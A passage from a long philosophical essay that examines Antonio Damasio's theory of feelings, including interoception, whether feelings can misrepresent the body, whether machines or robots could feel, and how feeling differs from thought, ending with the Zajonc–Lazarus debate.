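These nerve fibres may sense chemicals along their whole length. Neurons usually communicate at synapses, narrow junctions where one cell releases a chemical and the next detects it. In volume transmission, chemicals drift through the fluid around the cells and act on any fibre that has receptors for them. Experiments have shown that several substances can affect the vagus nerve in this way, including serotonin and capsaicin, the hot ingredient of chilli peppers. Singer and Damasio also raise the possibility that a chemical might change a fibre's voltage too little to trigger an impulse,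 but that this change could still travel along the fibre and alter what it releases at the end. They say that few studies have identified the molecules involved. Some of the experiments used pieces of nerve outside the body, and those experiments can't show how much this sensing contributes to a feeling.

Nerve fibres that lie close together may also influence one another through their electric fields, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Researchers have demonstrated this in some parts of the brain, including the cerebellum. The fibres of the vagus nerve are tightly bundled, so they meet the conditions for it. But Singer and Damasio acknowledge that nobody has confirmed that it happens in the interoceptive system, let alone that it plays a part in feeling.

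A few brain regions also lack the barrier that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. They include the subfornical organ and the area postrema, a brainstem region that detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Their direct contact with blood is well established, but it doesn't explain feeling by itself, since the subfornical organ also helps to regulate the kidneys without the person noticing.

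These nerves may lack myelin simply to save energy. The sheath takes energy to build and maintain, and Damasio acknowledged in 2013 that it may be worth having only on thick fibres. Because pain is urgent, he doubted the explanation that signals from inside the body don't need to be fast. He preferred the idea that evolution left the fibres bare so that they could sense their surroundings. Even if he is right, a fibre can sense chemicals without producing a feeling.

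### The "feeling mind" and the "modern mind"

Singer and Damasio use these differences to support their division between the "feeling mind" and the "modern mind". A well-insulated fibre either fires an impulse or doesn't, which they compare to the binary signals of a digital computer. They call interoceptive signalling analogue because it can vary continuously, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The feeling mind consists of homeostatic feelings and relies mainly on slow, analogue signals, while the modern mind covers perception, reflection and language and relies mainly on fast, digital ones. They call the second modern because it evolved later, and they think digital signalling probably developed from analogue signalling, becoming faster and more reliable but no longer continuous.

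The contrast between graded and all-or-nothing signals matches some differences in experience. Someone with flu can feel slightly or very ill for days, while a sentence consists of separate words. But bare fibres also fire all-or-nothing impulses, and Singer and Damasio accept that some neurons may carry both kinds of signal. In 2013 Damasio proposed that the brain registers the strength of a bodily disturbance partly by how many fibres fire at once, which would be a graded quantity made up of all-or-nothing impulses. Seeing is part of the modern mind, but it begins with analogue signals, because the light-sensitive cells in the retina respond with continuous changes in voltage.

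Pain is also hard to fit into this division. Singer and Damasio count it as a homeostatic feeling and describe the feeling mind as slow and continuous. But they also say the spinal cord pathways, which carry most pain signals, are for "time-sensitive alarm signals".

Damasio has also changed how he classifies the muscle sense. In 1994, he counted signals from muscles and joints as part of a feeling. In an excerpt from his 2021 book in Nautilus, he still includes muscle tension among the things people know through feelings. But Singer and Damasio assign the sense of one's own movements to the modern mind. Muscles have thin fibres that detect fatigue, so the feeling mind keeps some access to them. But a person who notices that their jaw is clenched would apparently be using both minds, although it seems to them like a single experience.

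### From different nerves to a different kind of state

Even if Singer and Damasio are right about all the physiology, it concerns the vehicle of a feeling, the physical process that carries its content, and different vehicles can carry the same content. A watch with hands and a watch with digits can both show three o'clock, and both can be wrong. Singer and Damasio themselves write that analogue systems use continuous signals to represent information, so being analogue is one way of representing something.

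The form of a representation could still distinguish feeling from reasoning with concepts. The hands of a watch can't express "if" or "not", and perhaps an analogue body map can't either. But neither can a photograph, so this argument would put feelings in the same class as visual images, as Damasio did in 1994.

The olfactory nerve, which runs from the nose to the brain, has no myelin. In 2013 Damasio named it as one of the places where fibres are thought to influence each other electrically. Yet he generally doesn't count smell as a feeling. Some fibres in the skin that respond to gentle stroking also lack myelin, and he includes these in the interoceptive system. If stroking counts as feeling because its fibres lack myelin, smell should count too. Damasio could reply that smells carry information about the outside world, but that would distinguish smell from feeling by what each is about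 rather than by myelin.

A lack of myelin is not enough to produce a feeling either. The vagus nerve constantly carries signals about circulation and digestion, mostly through unmyelinated fibres, and people notice very few of these signals.

Measuring something often requires mixing with it, so the claim that body and nerves mix doesn't show that there is no gap between a feeling and what is felt. A thermometer in a bath, for example, works because heat flows into it from the water, which cools the water very slightly. Damasio and Damasio emphasise that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body and can change what it senses. After an injury, for example, it can produce pain and then release chemicals that reduce the pain. They say nothing comparable exists between the nervous system and the outside world. This is a difference between feeling a pain and looking at a tree, but it doesn't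 rule out representation, because a thermostat also changes the temperature it measures and can still measure it wrongly.

Singer and Damasio's account of what happens in the brain also favours a modest version of the hybrid model. Signals from the vagus nerve arrive in the nucleus tractus solitarius, a group of cells in the lower brainstem. They write that the signals form "a detailed representation of the viscera" there, and that the insula later maps them again. On this account, the mixing affects how information enters the nervous system, and the brain still makes maps from it. When Damasio denied in 2021 that interoception is "a plain perceptual representation of the body", he may have meant that it is a representation, but not a plain one.

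Schlicht's paper suggests another way a feeling could concern the body without representing it. He separates representation from intentionality, which is being directed at something. He holds that whole organisms are directed at things, while mental states and the mechanisms behind them represent things. A single cell is directed at the nutrients it needs, though nothing inside it has to stand for them. Hunger might similarly direct an animal towards food without any inner image of an empty stomach, though Schlicht doesn't make this argument himself. He also thinks an organism needs representations to be directed at something that doesn't exist, and some feelings seem to be directed at parts of the body that don't exist.

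### Whether a feeling can be mistaken

A representation can be wrong, so a state that could never be wrong is probably not a representation. Lundh takes the hybrid model to imply that feelings are never wrong. He argues that to feel tired is to be tired, and that nobody feels tired and then discovers they were mistaken. He offers this as his own understanding of Damasio, not as something Damasio wrote.

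The argument depends on what "tired" means. If being tired is having the feeling, Lundh is right, but people can be just as certain of how things look. Someone looking at a straight stick half under water can be wrong about the stick, but not about the fact that it looks bent to them. If being tired means that the body needs rest, a person can feel tired when their body doesn't need rest.

A feeling misrepresents the body if it represents the body as being in a condition that it isn't in. But it is hard to say what a feeling represents. If hunger represents low blood sugar, it is nearly always wrong, since the people who wore glucose sensors in Singapore were often hungry but rarely had low glucose, but if it represents that it would be good to eat soon, it is usually right. One way to decide is to ask what the feeling is for. If feelings exist to help regulate the body, as Damasio thinks,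 a feeling goes wrong when it prompts a correction the body doesn't need, or reassures a person whose body is in danger.

After an amputation, some people feel pain, warmth or movement in the missing limb. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio explains that the brain stores a map of what the body is usually like and relies on it when current signals stop arriving. A patient can feel real pain in a foot while knowing that the foot is gone. By Schlicht's criterion, a state directed at a foot that doesn't exist requires a representation. Phantom pain is also a problem for a strong version of the hybrid model, because there is no foot for the nerves to mix with. Injured nerves in the stump may contribute to the pain, but the patient feels it in the missing foot.

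Pain can also appear in the wrong part of an intact body. A heart attack may hurt in the left arm, and an inflamed gallbladder may hurt under the right shoulder blade. The usual explanation is that nerves from the organ and from the place that hurts connect to the same cells in the spinal cord. Damasio argued in 1994 that people had exaggerated such mapping errors, but he didn't deny that they occur.

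A supporter of the hybrid model could answer that the pain itself is never wrong and that the brain only adds a wrong location, but this doesn't help with feelings that have no location. Damasio told Nautilus that people who can't breathe become agitated because the brainstem detects a lack of oxygen, but the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide. A pilot whose cabin loses pressure still breathes out carbon dioxide, so the pilot may feel cheerful and then pass out without ever feeling short of breath. A feeling of well-being should reflect a body in good condition, yet the pilot can feel well while the brain is running out of oxygen.

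In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students photographs of semi-nude women while playing fake heartbeats that the students believed were their own. The students tended to rate a woman as more attractive if the heartbeat changed during her photograph. They got their false belief about their hearts by listening, so the experiment doesn't show that their hearts felt any different.

A 2019 experiment by Pierpaolo Iodice and colleagues came closer to showing a false feeling. People pedalled an exercise bike while hearing what they took to be their own heartbeat. When the sound was faster than their real heart rate, they rated the effort as greater than when they pedalled equally hard with accurate feedback. A slower sound didn't make the effort seem smaller. If the ratings reflect what the cyclists felt, they felt their bodies working harder than their bodies really were, which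 is close to feeling tired by mistake. But the sound may have influenced only the ratings they gave.

Damasio's own theory seems to imply that some feelings are false. Through the as-if body loop, a person can feel as if their heart were racing while it beats normally. Damasio compares the simulated body maps to recalled images, and remembering a face isn't a mistake just because the person has left the room. But someone who remembers a face doesn't usually think they are seeing it, whereas a simulated feeling seems to be about the body as it is now.

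A misleading feeling can still represent the body accurately. People who posed facial expressions muscle by muscle for Paul Ekman, without knowing his purpose, reported some of the matching emotion. Someone who feels a little happy for this reason may be sensing their face correctly, and any mistake would be about whether they have something to be happy about.

It would be hard to explain how people learn from their feelings if a feeling were just the combined state of nerves and body, as a supporter of the hybrid model could say. Phantom pain would then be a state that, like a broken leg, cannot be mistaken. In the Nautilus excerpt, Damasio says that feelings "carry important knowledge", such as whether the stomach is full or the breathing laboured. A person can learn from a feeling that their stomach is full only if the two are separate enough for the feeling to be wrong.

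## Whether feeling needs a living body

A thermostat can misread the temperature of a room, but people don't think it feels cold. If feelings represent the state of the body, Damasio has to explain how they differ from a thermostat's readings. He has pointed to a nervous system, living tissue and a life that can end, and has emphasized them differently at different times. Whether a machine could feel depends on which of these are necessary.

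### From a thermostat to a bumblebee

A thermostat regulates a room by comparing its temperature with a setting and switching the heating on or off, but it has no needs of its own. An automatic insulin pump is a harder case, because it helps to keep a diabetic person alive by measuring their blood sugar and adjusting the dose. But an error that killed the patient would leave the pump undamaged. *From chemistry to cognition* makes a similar point about self-driving cars and the software that schedules work in data centres. They balance competing demands on behalf of passengers or operators, and have almost no "owned viability", meaning a stake in their own survival.

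A bacterium has a life to lose, and it detects chemicals around it and responds in ways that keep it alive. Damasio and Damasio call this sensing, not feeling. A bacterium has no nervous system with which to map its own state, so it doesn't represent the problem it is solving. In his 2021 book, which Lundh quotes, Damasio describes sensing as the "most elementary variety of cognition", though not as a mental process. So in his own terms, cognition in the broad sense is older than feeling, and feeling can have preceded only later kinds of cognition, such as reasoning.

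Bacteria are also a problem for the hybrid model. A bacterium's sensors are part of its single cell, so if mixing with the body's chemistry were enough for feeling, a bacterium should feel. Damasio says bacteria don't feel, because they lack representations. He therefore seems committed to the view that feeling involves representing the body.

Arthur Reber and František Baluška disagree with Damasio about bacteria and hold that all cells are conscious. Damasio notes that anaesthetics suspend sensing in bacteria and plants, which might support their view. Lundh wonders whether sensing in these organisms is therefore more like our own sensations than we tend to admit. Damasio argues that consciousness depends on sensing, so a drug that stops sensing stops consciousness too. That is enough to answer the point about anaesthetics, because the same drug can stop both bacterial sensing and human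 consciousness without the two being alike.

Damasio thinks feeling begins with nervous systems. According to The Common Reader, he says in his 2026 book that even a bumblebee's ganglia (small clusters of nerve cells) are enough for feeling. He told Nautilus that all mammals and birds are conscious, as are fish and probably most reptiles. The writer Siri Hustvedt takes his account to include worms.

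The anatomy alone doesn't establish this. According to a review of *The Four Realms of Existence*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux describes much the same loops between organs and nervous system but doesn't say they produce feelings. Damasio's evidence about the brainstem comes from people and other vertebrates, and bees have no brainstem. Insects also have no myelin, so its absence can't distinguish a bee's nerves for feeling from its nerves for seeing. If bees feel, the details of human anatomy that Damasio emphasises can't all be necessary for feeling.

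### The argument from vulnerability

Damasio doesn't set out his case for living bodies as a formal argument, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Feelings exist because they help an organism to regulate its life.
2. That life can end, which is why some states of the body are good for the organism and others are bad.
3. The character of a feeling depends on the living tissue that takes part in producing it.
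4. A system without such tissue therefore has no feelings, or has something different from ours.

The first two steps offer an explanation of valence. Low blood sugar is bad for a person but not for the meter that measures it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) likewise describes hunger as a condition that matters to the living body that has it. But starvation is also bad for a bacterium, which in Damasio's view feels nothing, so having something at stake is not enough for feeling.

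A living body may not be necessary for feeling. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive, but a camera forms images even though it has no life to protect. Feelings could likewise have evolved to protect life and still be possible in something that isn't alive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises this as the central challenge for theories that base consciousness on bodily self-regulation. Such regulation may be necessary for consciousness, or it may only be the way consciousness happened to evolve.

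The third step rests mainly on the exposed nerve fibres and the mixing of body and nerves, and there is little evidence that these affect feeling. Damasio also argues more generally, in passages that Lundh quotes from the 2021 book, that it is "bizarre" to suppose that minds don't depend on what supports them, because an experience is always that of a particular kind of organism in a particular state. That is a good reason to expect a robot's feelings, if it had any, to be unlike ours. But an octopus's hunger is presumably unlike ours too, and Damasio told Science News, in *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, that he would be "flabbergasted" if someone said octopuses weren't conscious.

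It is easy to believe that a machine's feelings would differ from a person's. To support the stronger conclusion that a machine can't feel at all, Damasio would need to show that living tissue does something for feeling that no other material could do.

### Robots with soft skin

Damasio has also proposed building machines with something like feelings. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that engineers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They suggest giving robots the overriding goal of preserving themselves, and building them from soft materials that can be damaged and can detect the damage.

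Nerdist describes one such material that engineers had already made, an electronic skin consisting of a rubbery sheet with droplets of liquid metal inside. When the skin tears, the droplets rupture and change how well the damaged surface conducts electricity, so the robot can detect the damage. Man and Damasio begin by "introducing vulnerability", whereas engineers usually make robots more resilient by adding armour or computing power.

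They expected such robots to show equivalents of feeling, to work better in varied environments and to help scientists study consciousness. In their conclusion, which Nerdist quotes, they write more cautiously that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never have a full inner life in the human sense.

Neither rubber nor liquid metal is alive, so this proposal relies on vulnerability without requiring living tissue. In Damasio's terms, a robot that detects a tear is only sensing. Man and Damasio wanted robots to go further and represent their internal state so that they could "experience that state in a mental space", as quoted in the blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). Engineers can make a robot store and use information about its own damage, but Damasio's theory has to explain what would turn that information into an experience.

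### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried out part of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and, in a second version, pictures of clothing. The network learns by adjusting its connections after each example, and its learning rate sets how large the adjustments are. The network corrects its mistakes slowly if the rate is too low, but each new example can disrupt what it has already learned if the rate is too high.

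Man and colleagues made the network's learning rate depend on which digits it "ingested". The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could ingest or reject the current digit. It first classified the digit to predict whether the rate would rise or fall. It then tested one copy of itself at the new rate and another at the current rate on recent images, and ingested the digit if the new rate gave more correct answers.

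Man and colleagues made the environment unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. One swap, for instance, made "nine" the correct answer for every picture of a 0 and reversed the picture's effect on the learning rate. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate stayed at its starting value and one whose rate drifted at random, and ran each 20 times.

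The network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate when there were no swaps. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate, up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. The self-regulating network also had the best average performance when calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps. But it tended to keep its learning rate high after the frequent swaps ended, which may have made it less accurate in the calm periods.

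The experiment shows that a network can benefit from controlling how fast it learns, but it is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. All three networks started at the same low rate, and Man and colleagues didn't test a network with a higher constant rate, which might also have coped with rapid change. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their design with standard methods for adjusting the learning rate, and that both sets of pictures were simple.

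The network was also less exposed to its own mistakes than the description suggests. In the pseudocode that Man and colleagues print, the change in the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the actual digit. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it tests a higher rate, and if it accepts that rate, its learning rate rises. By contrast, a person who eats a poisonous mushroom after mistaking it for an edible one is still poisoned. The network can still harm itself by choosing a rate that suits recent images but not later ones, but nothing in the procedure can end its existence.

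Man and colleagues criticise earlier "homeostatic" machines because their designers programmed them to keep an arbitrary value within a range. Their own network avoids part of this criticism, since its learning rate affects how well it works. But they also chose the measure of success, which was accuracy on a task they had set. They don't report that the network felt anything, and the results give no reason to think it did.

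### Damasio's position since 2021

In 2021 Damasio told Science News that conscious robots would need "a bit of vulnerability". He said a computer that could regulate itself and sense when something had gone wrong would be on the way to having feelings. This is close to the 2019 proposal and doesn't mention living tissue.

Singer and Damasio put more weight on physiology in 2025. They write that AI is good at reproducing perception, reasoning and language but struggles with interoception, which depends on slow, continuous signals. Digital computers can imitate these signals, but often very inefficiently. Singer and Damasio mention memristors as a possible alternative. These are electronic components whose response depends on earlier signals, somewhat like a neuron's. They object to current designs but leave open whether future hardware could do better.

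Damasio is blunter about existing systems in his 2026 book. In passages quoted by The Common Reader, he writes that language models such as ChatGPT have no body and therefore "no possibility of such feelings", and that artificial minds "have nothing to lose". But he says that nobody can rule out a machine developing a sense of itself, although it wouldn't have a consciousness like ours.

Damasio gave Nautilus a similar answer about robots. When the interviewer asked whether having a body would make a difference, he acknowledged that a robot is vulnerable, since someone can disconnect it or destroy it with an axe. But he said human vulnerability is a different kind, because people are born, grow, decline and die, while a robot has an off switch that always works the same way. When asked whether engineers could program a robot to decay, he said they could, but that nobody knows enough about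 robots.

This leaves his position unsettled. If feeling depends on gradual decline, engineers could presumably build that into a robot, and batteries and joints already wear out. But making a robot more fragile won't give it feelings if they depend on living tissue.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. *Probing for consciousness in machines* interprets Damasio's theory this way and treats his 1999 account of the self as well suited to artificial systems.

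Suppose a robot needs coolant to keep its processors from burning out, and has an internal state that corresponds to thirst. The state gets stronger as the coolant runs low. It interrupts other tasks, makes the robot search unfamiliar places, competes with the need to avoid danger, and stops when the robot refills. The robot also learns from this state to take more coolant on its next long trip. If the robot never finds any coolant, it is destroyed, whereas when the insulin pump fails, the patient is harmed.

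Damasio explains the purpose of thirst by effects like these. Singer and Damasio add that homeostatic feelings must be conscious to guide behaviour. If they are right, the robot's state must be conscious too, because it guides the same behaviour. If the robot feels nothing, an unfelt state can do everything thirst does, and Damasio's explanation of why thirst is felt fails. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a general version of this problem in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. If two systems learn, plan, cooperate and represent themselves equally well, and only one is conscious because of its material, consciousness does not seem to play an important psychological role.

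Damasio could answer that nothing in a robot would really play the role that thirst plays. Hormones and other chemicals affect the whole body at once, and perhaps only something like living tissue can regulate itself as subtly. This may be true, but then tissue would matter only because of the regulation it makes possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* credits Klatzmann and Doerig with separating the claim that biology is necessary in itself from the claim that biological properties make certain kinds of information processing possible. A functionalist can accept the second claim, and researchers can test it by studying what those properties contribute.

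He could instead say that the robot's goal is not really its own. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) cites him in support of this distinction. An organism builds itself and has its own drives, while an AI pursues goals that its designers imposed. This difference in origin is real, but it is less clear why it should affect what the system feels now, since no animal chose its drives either. Living bodies also keep repairing themselves during a coma, so self-repair isn't enough to produce feeling, though it could still be necessary.

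In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could support consciousness.

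Seth later argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. *Only what is alive can be conscious* contrasts his view with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life is itself computational. They don't claim that AI can be conscious, but if they are right about life, then life and computation are not really alternatives.

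People who side with Seth often say that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is more like wetness or more like adding. This disagreement doesn't affect the thirsty robot, because it isn't a simulation and can really run out of the coolant it needs. A language model that writes about being thirsty has no such need, so even a functionalist who ties thirst to bodily regulation can agree with Damasio that it isn't thirsty.

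The functionalist reply shows that Damasio can't easily combine his claim that feelings must be conscious to do their job with the claim that only living tissue can feel, though it doesn't prove that the robot feels anything. He could give up the first claim and say that living bodies came to use feeling for a job that other materials could do without it. He would then need separate evidence that feeling requires living tissue, and the physiology so far doesn't provide it.

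If the functionalists are right, the difference between hunger and the thought that it is time to eat also lies in what each does. Hunger persists when a person tries to ignore it, grows with time and usually fades after a meal, while the thought can be part of planning a meal for next Tuesday.

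## What counts as thinking

Hunger and the thought that it is time to eat do different things, but whether hunger is itself a thought depends on what "thought" means. Philosophers and psychologists have used the word, and the related word "cognition", for anything from all conscious experience to only reasoning with concepts. Hunger is a thought in the broad senses and probably not in the narrow one, so anyone who says that feeling is or isn't a kind of thinking has to say which sense they mean.

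### Everything we are conscious of

René Descartes, whose supposed mistake gave Damasio's *Descartes' Error* its title, defined thought in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) as "all that which happens in us such that we are conscious of it", in Boris Hennig's translation from *A Problem with Descartes' Definition of Thought*. Under this definition, what happens in us counts as thought only insofar as we are conscious of it. Descartes explicitly included sensing, along with understanding, willing and imagining.

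The restriction matters because people are conscious of some bodily processes only part of the time. Breathing continues in dreamless sleep, so the experience of breathing is a thought but the movement of the lungs isn't. Descartes used the example of walking. Someone who dreams of walking is wrong that their legs are moving but right that they seem to be walking, and only the seeming is thought. By the same reasoning, felt hunger and the pain of a headache are thoughts.

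Descartes wanted to know what people can't doubt about themselves. They can't doubt that they seem to be in pain, just as they can't doubt that they seem to be reasoning. His definition of thinking therefore covers everything conscious, including both feeling and reasoning.

Descartes distinguished two kinds of thinking, understanding and imagining, in the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*. When the mind understands something, he wrote, it turns to its own ideas, but when it imagines something, it turns towards the body. We can understand a figure with a thousand sides as easily as a triangle, but we can't picture it clearly. He believed he could lose his imagination and still be the same person. So he thought some kinds of thinking were closer to the body than others.

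### Any use of information

Cognitive psychologists use a broad sense of "thinking" that, unlike Descartes's, doesn't require consciousness. In 1967 Ulric Neisser defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". If signals from inside the body count as sensory input, the brain is engaged in cognition when it detects falling blood sugar and triggers the release of adrenaline, even if the person notices nothing.

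Duncan and Barrett (2007), in *Affect is a form of cognition*, apply Neisser's definition to affect, their word for any state that represents how something affects a person. They compare its basic form to a barometer that sums up how the person is doing in their surroundings. The person experiences the reading as feeling good or bad and, to a lesser extent, alert or sleepy.

Some researchers cite evidence that the brain doesn't keep affect and cognition apart. The amygdala, which many scientists regard as emotional, sends signals back to the visual cortex and changes how strongly it responds. In one experiment, researchers paired striped patterns with pictures that arouse emotion. The patterns later produced larger responses over the visual cortex about 50 milliseconds after they appeared, which is too early for the signal to have gone to the amygdala and back. Areas at the front of the brain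 that scientists usually regard as cognitive also help determine an object's value to the person.

Duncan and Barrett conclude that affect and cognition differ in how people experience them, but that no boundary between them exists in nature. The anatomical evidence doesn't establish this, because the same brain area can take part in two different processes. That evidence also isn't needed to show that affect is cognition in Neisser's sense, since affect obviously uses sensory information. And if feelings are experiences, a difference in experience could be the one that matters for a theory of feelings.

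Another tradition excludes feeling from cognition by definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Immanuel Kant and others in the eighteenth century divided the mind into knowing, feeling and willing, and used "cognition" only for knowing. Neisser's definition, by contrast, almost inevitably includes feeling.

### Spinoza's ideas of the body

Damasio prefers to trace his theory to Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher after whom he named his 2003 book. In the Project Gutenberg translation of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines emotion as changes in the body that raise or lower its power to act, "and also the ideas of such modifications". His Latin word was *affectus*, which many scholars now translate as "affect".

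Spinoza's account clearly resembles Damasio's. For Spinoza, a person who falls ill has less power to act, and their mind contains an idea of this loss. The bodily change corresponds roughly to what Damasio calls an emotion, and the idea of it to what he calls a feeling. Spinoza held that the mind consists of its idea of the body, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people become aware of the body largely through its changes. But he also thought that mind and body run in parallel, so the body doesn't cause the idea. In Damasio's account, the body changes first and the brain then maps the change.

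Spinoza is also hard to cite in support of separating feeling from thinking, because he regarded ideas as a form of thought. His *General Definition of the Affects* defines a passion as a confused idea by which the mind "affirms" that its body has a greater or lesser force of existing than before. Affirming something means taking it to be true, as in a judgment, so Spinoza's passions are something like confused judgments about the body. They also lead the mind to think of one thing rather than another.

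### Marks of thought in the narrow sense

In the narrow sense, a thought is a state built from concepts. The Open University contrasts such cognition with perception, but notes that many philosophers reject the contrast because what people already know affects how they see the world. A defender of the contrast can reply that perception interprets the world by a separate mechanism. In one illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. So the interpretation involved in seeing doesn't simply follow belief.

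Philosophers have proposed several marks for telling thoughts from other mental states. They don't always agree with one another.

Anyone who can think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tired can also think that Anna is tired and that Ben is hungry. The British philosopher Gareth Evans made this ability a requirement for thought in 1982. It implies that thoughts have parts, or concepts, that a person can recombine into other thoughts. Hunger doesn't seem to have such parts. Someone who feels hungry and tired can't rearrange these feelings into a feeling that Ben is hungry. No feeling corresponds to "if I were hungry" either, and a person who isn't hungry simply lacks the feeling.

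One mark of thinking is its independence from the present stimulus. People can think about a meal they ate last year or one that nobody will ever cook, whereas hunger concerns the body's present state. This mark is a matter of degree, because a habitual mealtime can make someone hungry when their body isn't short of food, and an amputee can feel pain in a foot that no longer exists. But in both cases the person feels as if their body is in some condition at that moment, while a thought can be explicitly about the past or future.

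**Voluntary control.** The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argues that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, defines cognitions as states containing representations under the organism's control. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Gut Reactions* remarks that this seems to make cognitions products of the will, and that organismic control and the will are both mysterious. Still, the idea is easy to apply. A person can decide to think about elephants, but as Metapsychology's review of the book points out, people don't choose to be afraid and often try not to be.

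People can make themselves afraid by imagining something frightening. Prinz replies that this doesn't turn ordinary fear into a thought, just as having the concept of red doesn't make seeing red conceptual. Belief is a bigger problem for defining thinking by control. Nobody can decide to believe that seven plus five is thirteen, even for a large reward, yet beliefs are standard examples of cognition. Prinz can answer that a belief contains concepts a person can bring to mind at will. That saves his definition, but it means the person controls the concepts in a belief, not whether they believe it.

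**A role in inference.** Beliefs can be premises and conclusions in reasoning. For example, someone who believes that a shop closes at six and that it is now five to six can conclude that it closes in five minutes. Hunger can make a person look for food without any reasoning, and to use it as a premise they first have to judge that they are hungry. Feelings can still provide evidence, since a pain in the foot is a good reason to check the shoe. But people don't reach pain or hunger as the conclusion of an argument, and being hungry an hour after lunch isn't illogical.

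**Truth or falsity.** Phantom pain and false feelings of effort suggest that feelings can misrepresent the body, so they have something like accuracy, as a portrait does. Truth seems to require something a person could affirm or deny, such as a claim about the portrait's sitter. According to a translator's note in the Standard Ebooks edition of Descartes, he and older philosophers used "perception" for merely noticing something, without affirming or denying it. In this sense, noticing a pain in one's foot is a perception, and judging that the foot is injured is a further step.

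The table shows how these marks apply to six examples. They include the jolt of fear a person feels at a noise downstairs, a mental image of an absent cat, and the belief that the shop closes at six.

| State | Concepts recombine | Independent of the present stimulus | Voluntary | Used in inference | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | No | Partly, since habit can cause it | No | Only through a judgment about it | No, but it can mislead |
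| A stab of pain | No | Rarely, as in phantom pain | No | Only through a judgment about it | No, but it can seem to be in the wrong place |
| Sudden fear | No, unless it includes the thought of a burglar | Partly, since it needs a noise but no burglar | No | Only through a thought of danger | No, but it may not fit the situation |
| A visual image | Partly, since its parts can change places | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Accurate or inaccurate |
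| A belief | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Silent arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable, but only silent arithmetic clearly has every mark. Belief isn't under voluntary control, so that mark can't be necessary for thought. Pain and hunger are furthest from arithmetic, and visual images are in between. A person can picture a cat with wings, or count the windows of their house by picturing each room, but can't picture there being no cat anywhere. Sudden fear is harder to place, because the answer depends on whether the thought of a burglar is part of the fear or only its cause.

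The requirements for concepts and inference separate thinking from feeling most clearly, but strict versions of them may also exclude much of what goes on in animals and babies from thinking. A dog that barks up a tree seems to believe something about a cat, though probably nobody could show that it can recombine its concepts as freely as Evans required.

### The Zajonc–Lazarus debate

In the 1980s two American psychologists argued over whether feeling requires thinking, and much of their disagreement was about the word "cognition". Robert Zajonc opened the debate in 1980 with *Feeling and Thinking*, which attacked the standard view that people must identify an object and weigh its features before they can like or dislike it. He argued that affect can come first and that it depends on a separate, partly independent system. He gave "I like Joe" as a typical feeling and "Joe is a boy" as a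 typical thought. He dealt only with preferences and set aside anger, guilt and shame.

Zajonc had trouble stating the basic difference between feeling and thought. He suggested that feelings are "heavier on energy" and thoughts heavier on information, and admitted that this came dangerously close to separating mind from body. He was more definite about which comes first. He followed Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of psychology, who thought that people become conscious of the feeling that accompanies an idea before the idea itself.

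In the best-known experiment in Zajonc's favour, *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed 24 people meaningless, irregular black octagons. Each person saw ten octagons, five times each, for one millisecond at a time and in dim red light. The researchers chose these conditions so that people would later be unable to recognise the shapes. They then showed each person ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, each pair for a full second. For each pair, the person said which octagon they liked better and which they thought they had seen before.

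People picked the old octagon as the familiar one 48 percent of the time, which is about chance, but they liked it better 60 percent of the time. Sixteen of the 24 people preferred the old shapes overall, while only five recognised them at a rate above chance. When people said they were sure of their answers, they chose the old shape 60 percent of the time for liking and 45 percent for recognition. They made the liking judgments slightly faster, in 2.76 seconds instead of 2.97, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment gave little support to the idea that affect is quicker.

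The result suggests that people can come to prefer something without being able to recognise it, but it doesn't show that they preferred it without processing any information. The brain must have registered something about the old shapes for people to prefer them, and that counts as cognition under Neisser's definition. A slight preference for one octagon may also be too weak to count as an emotion, as Richard Lazarus of the University of California at Berkeley argued in *On the primacy of cognition*, his 1984 reply to Zajonc.

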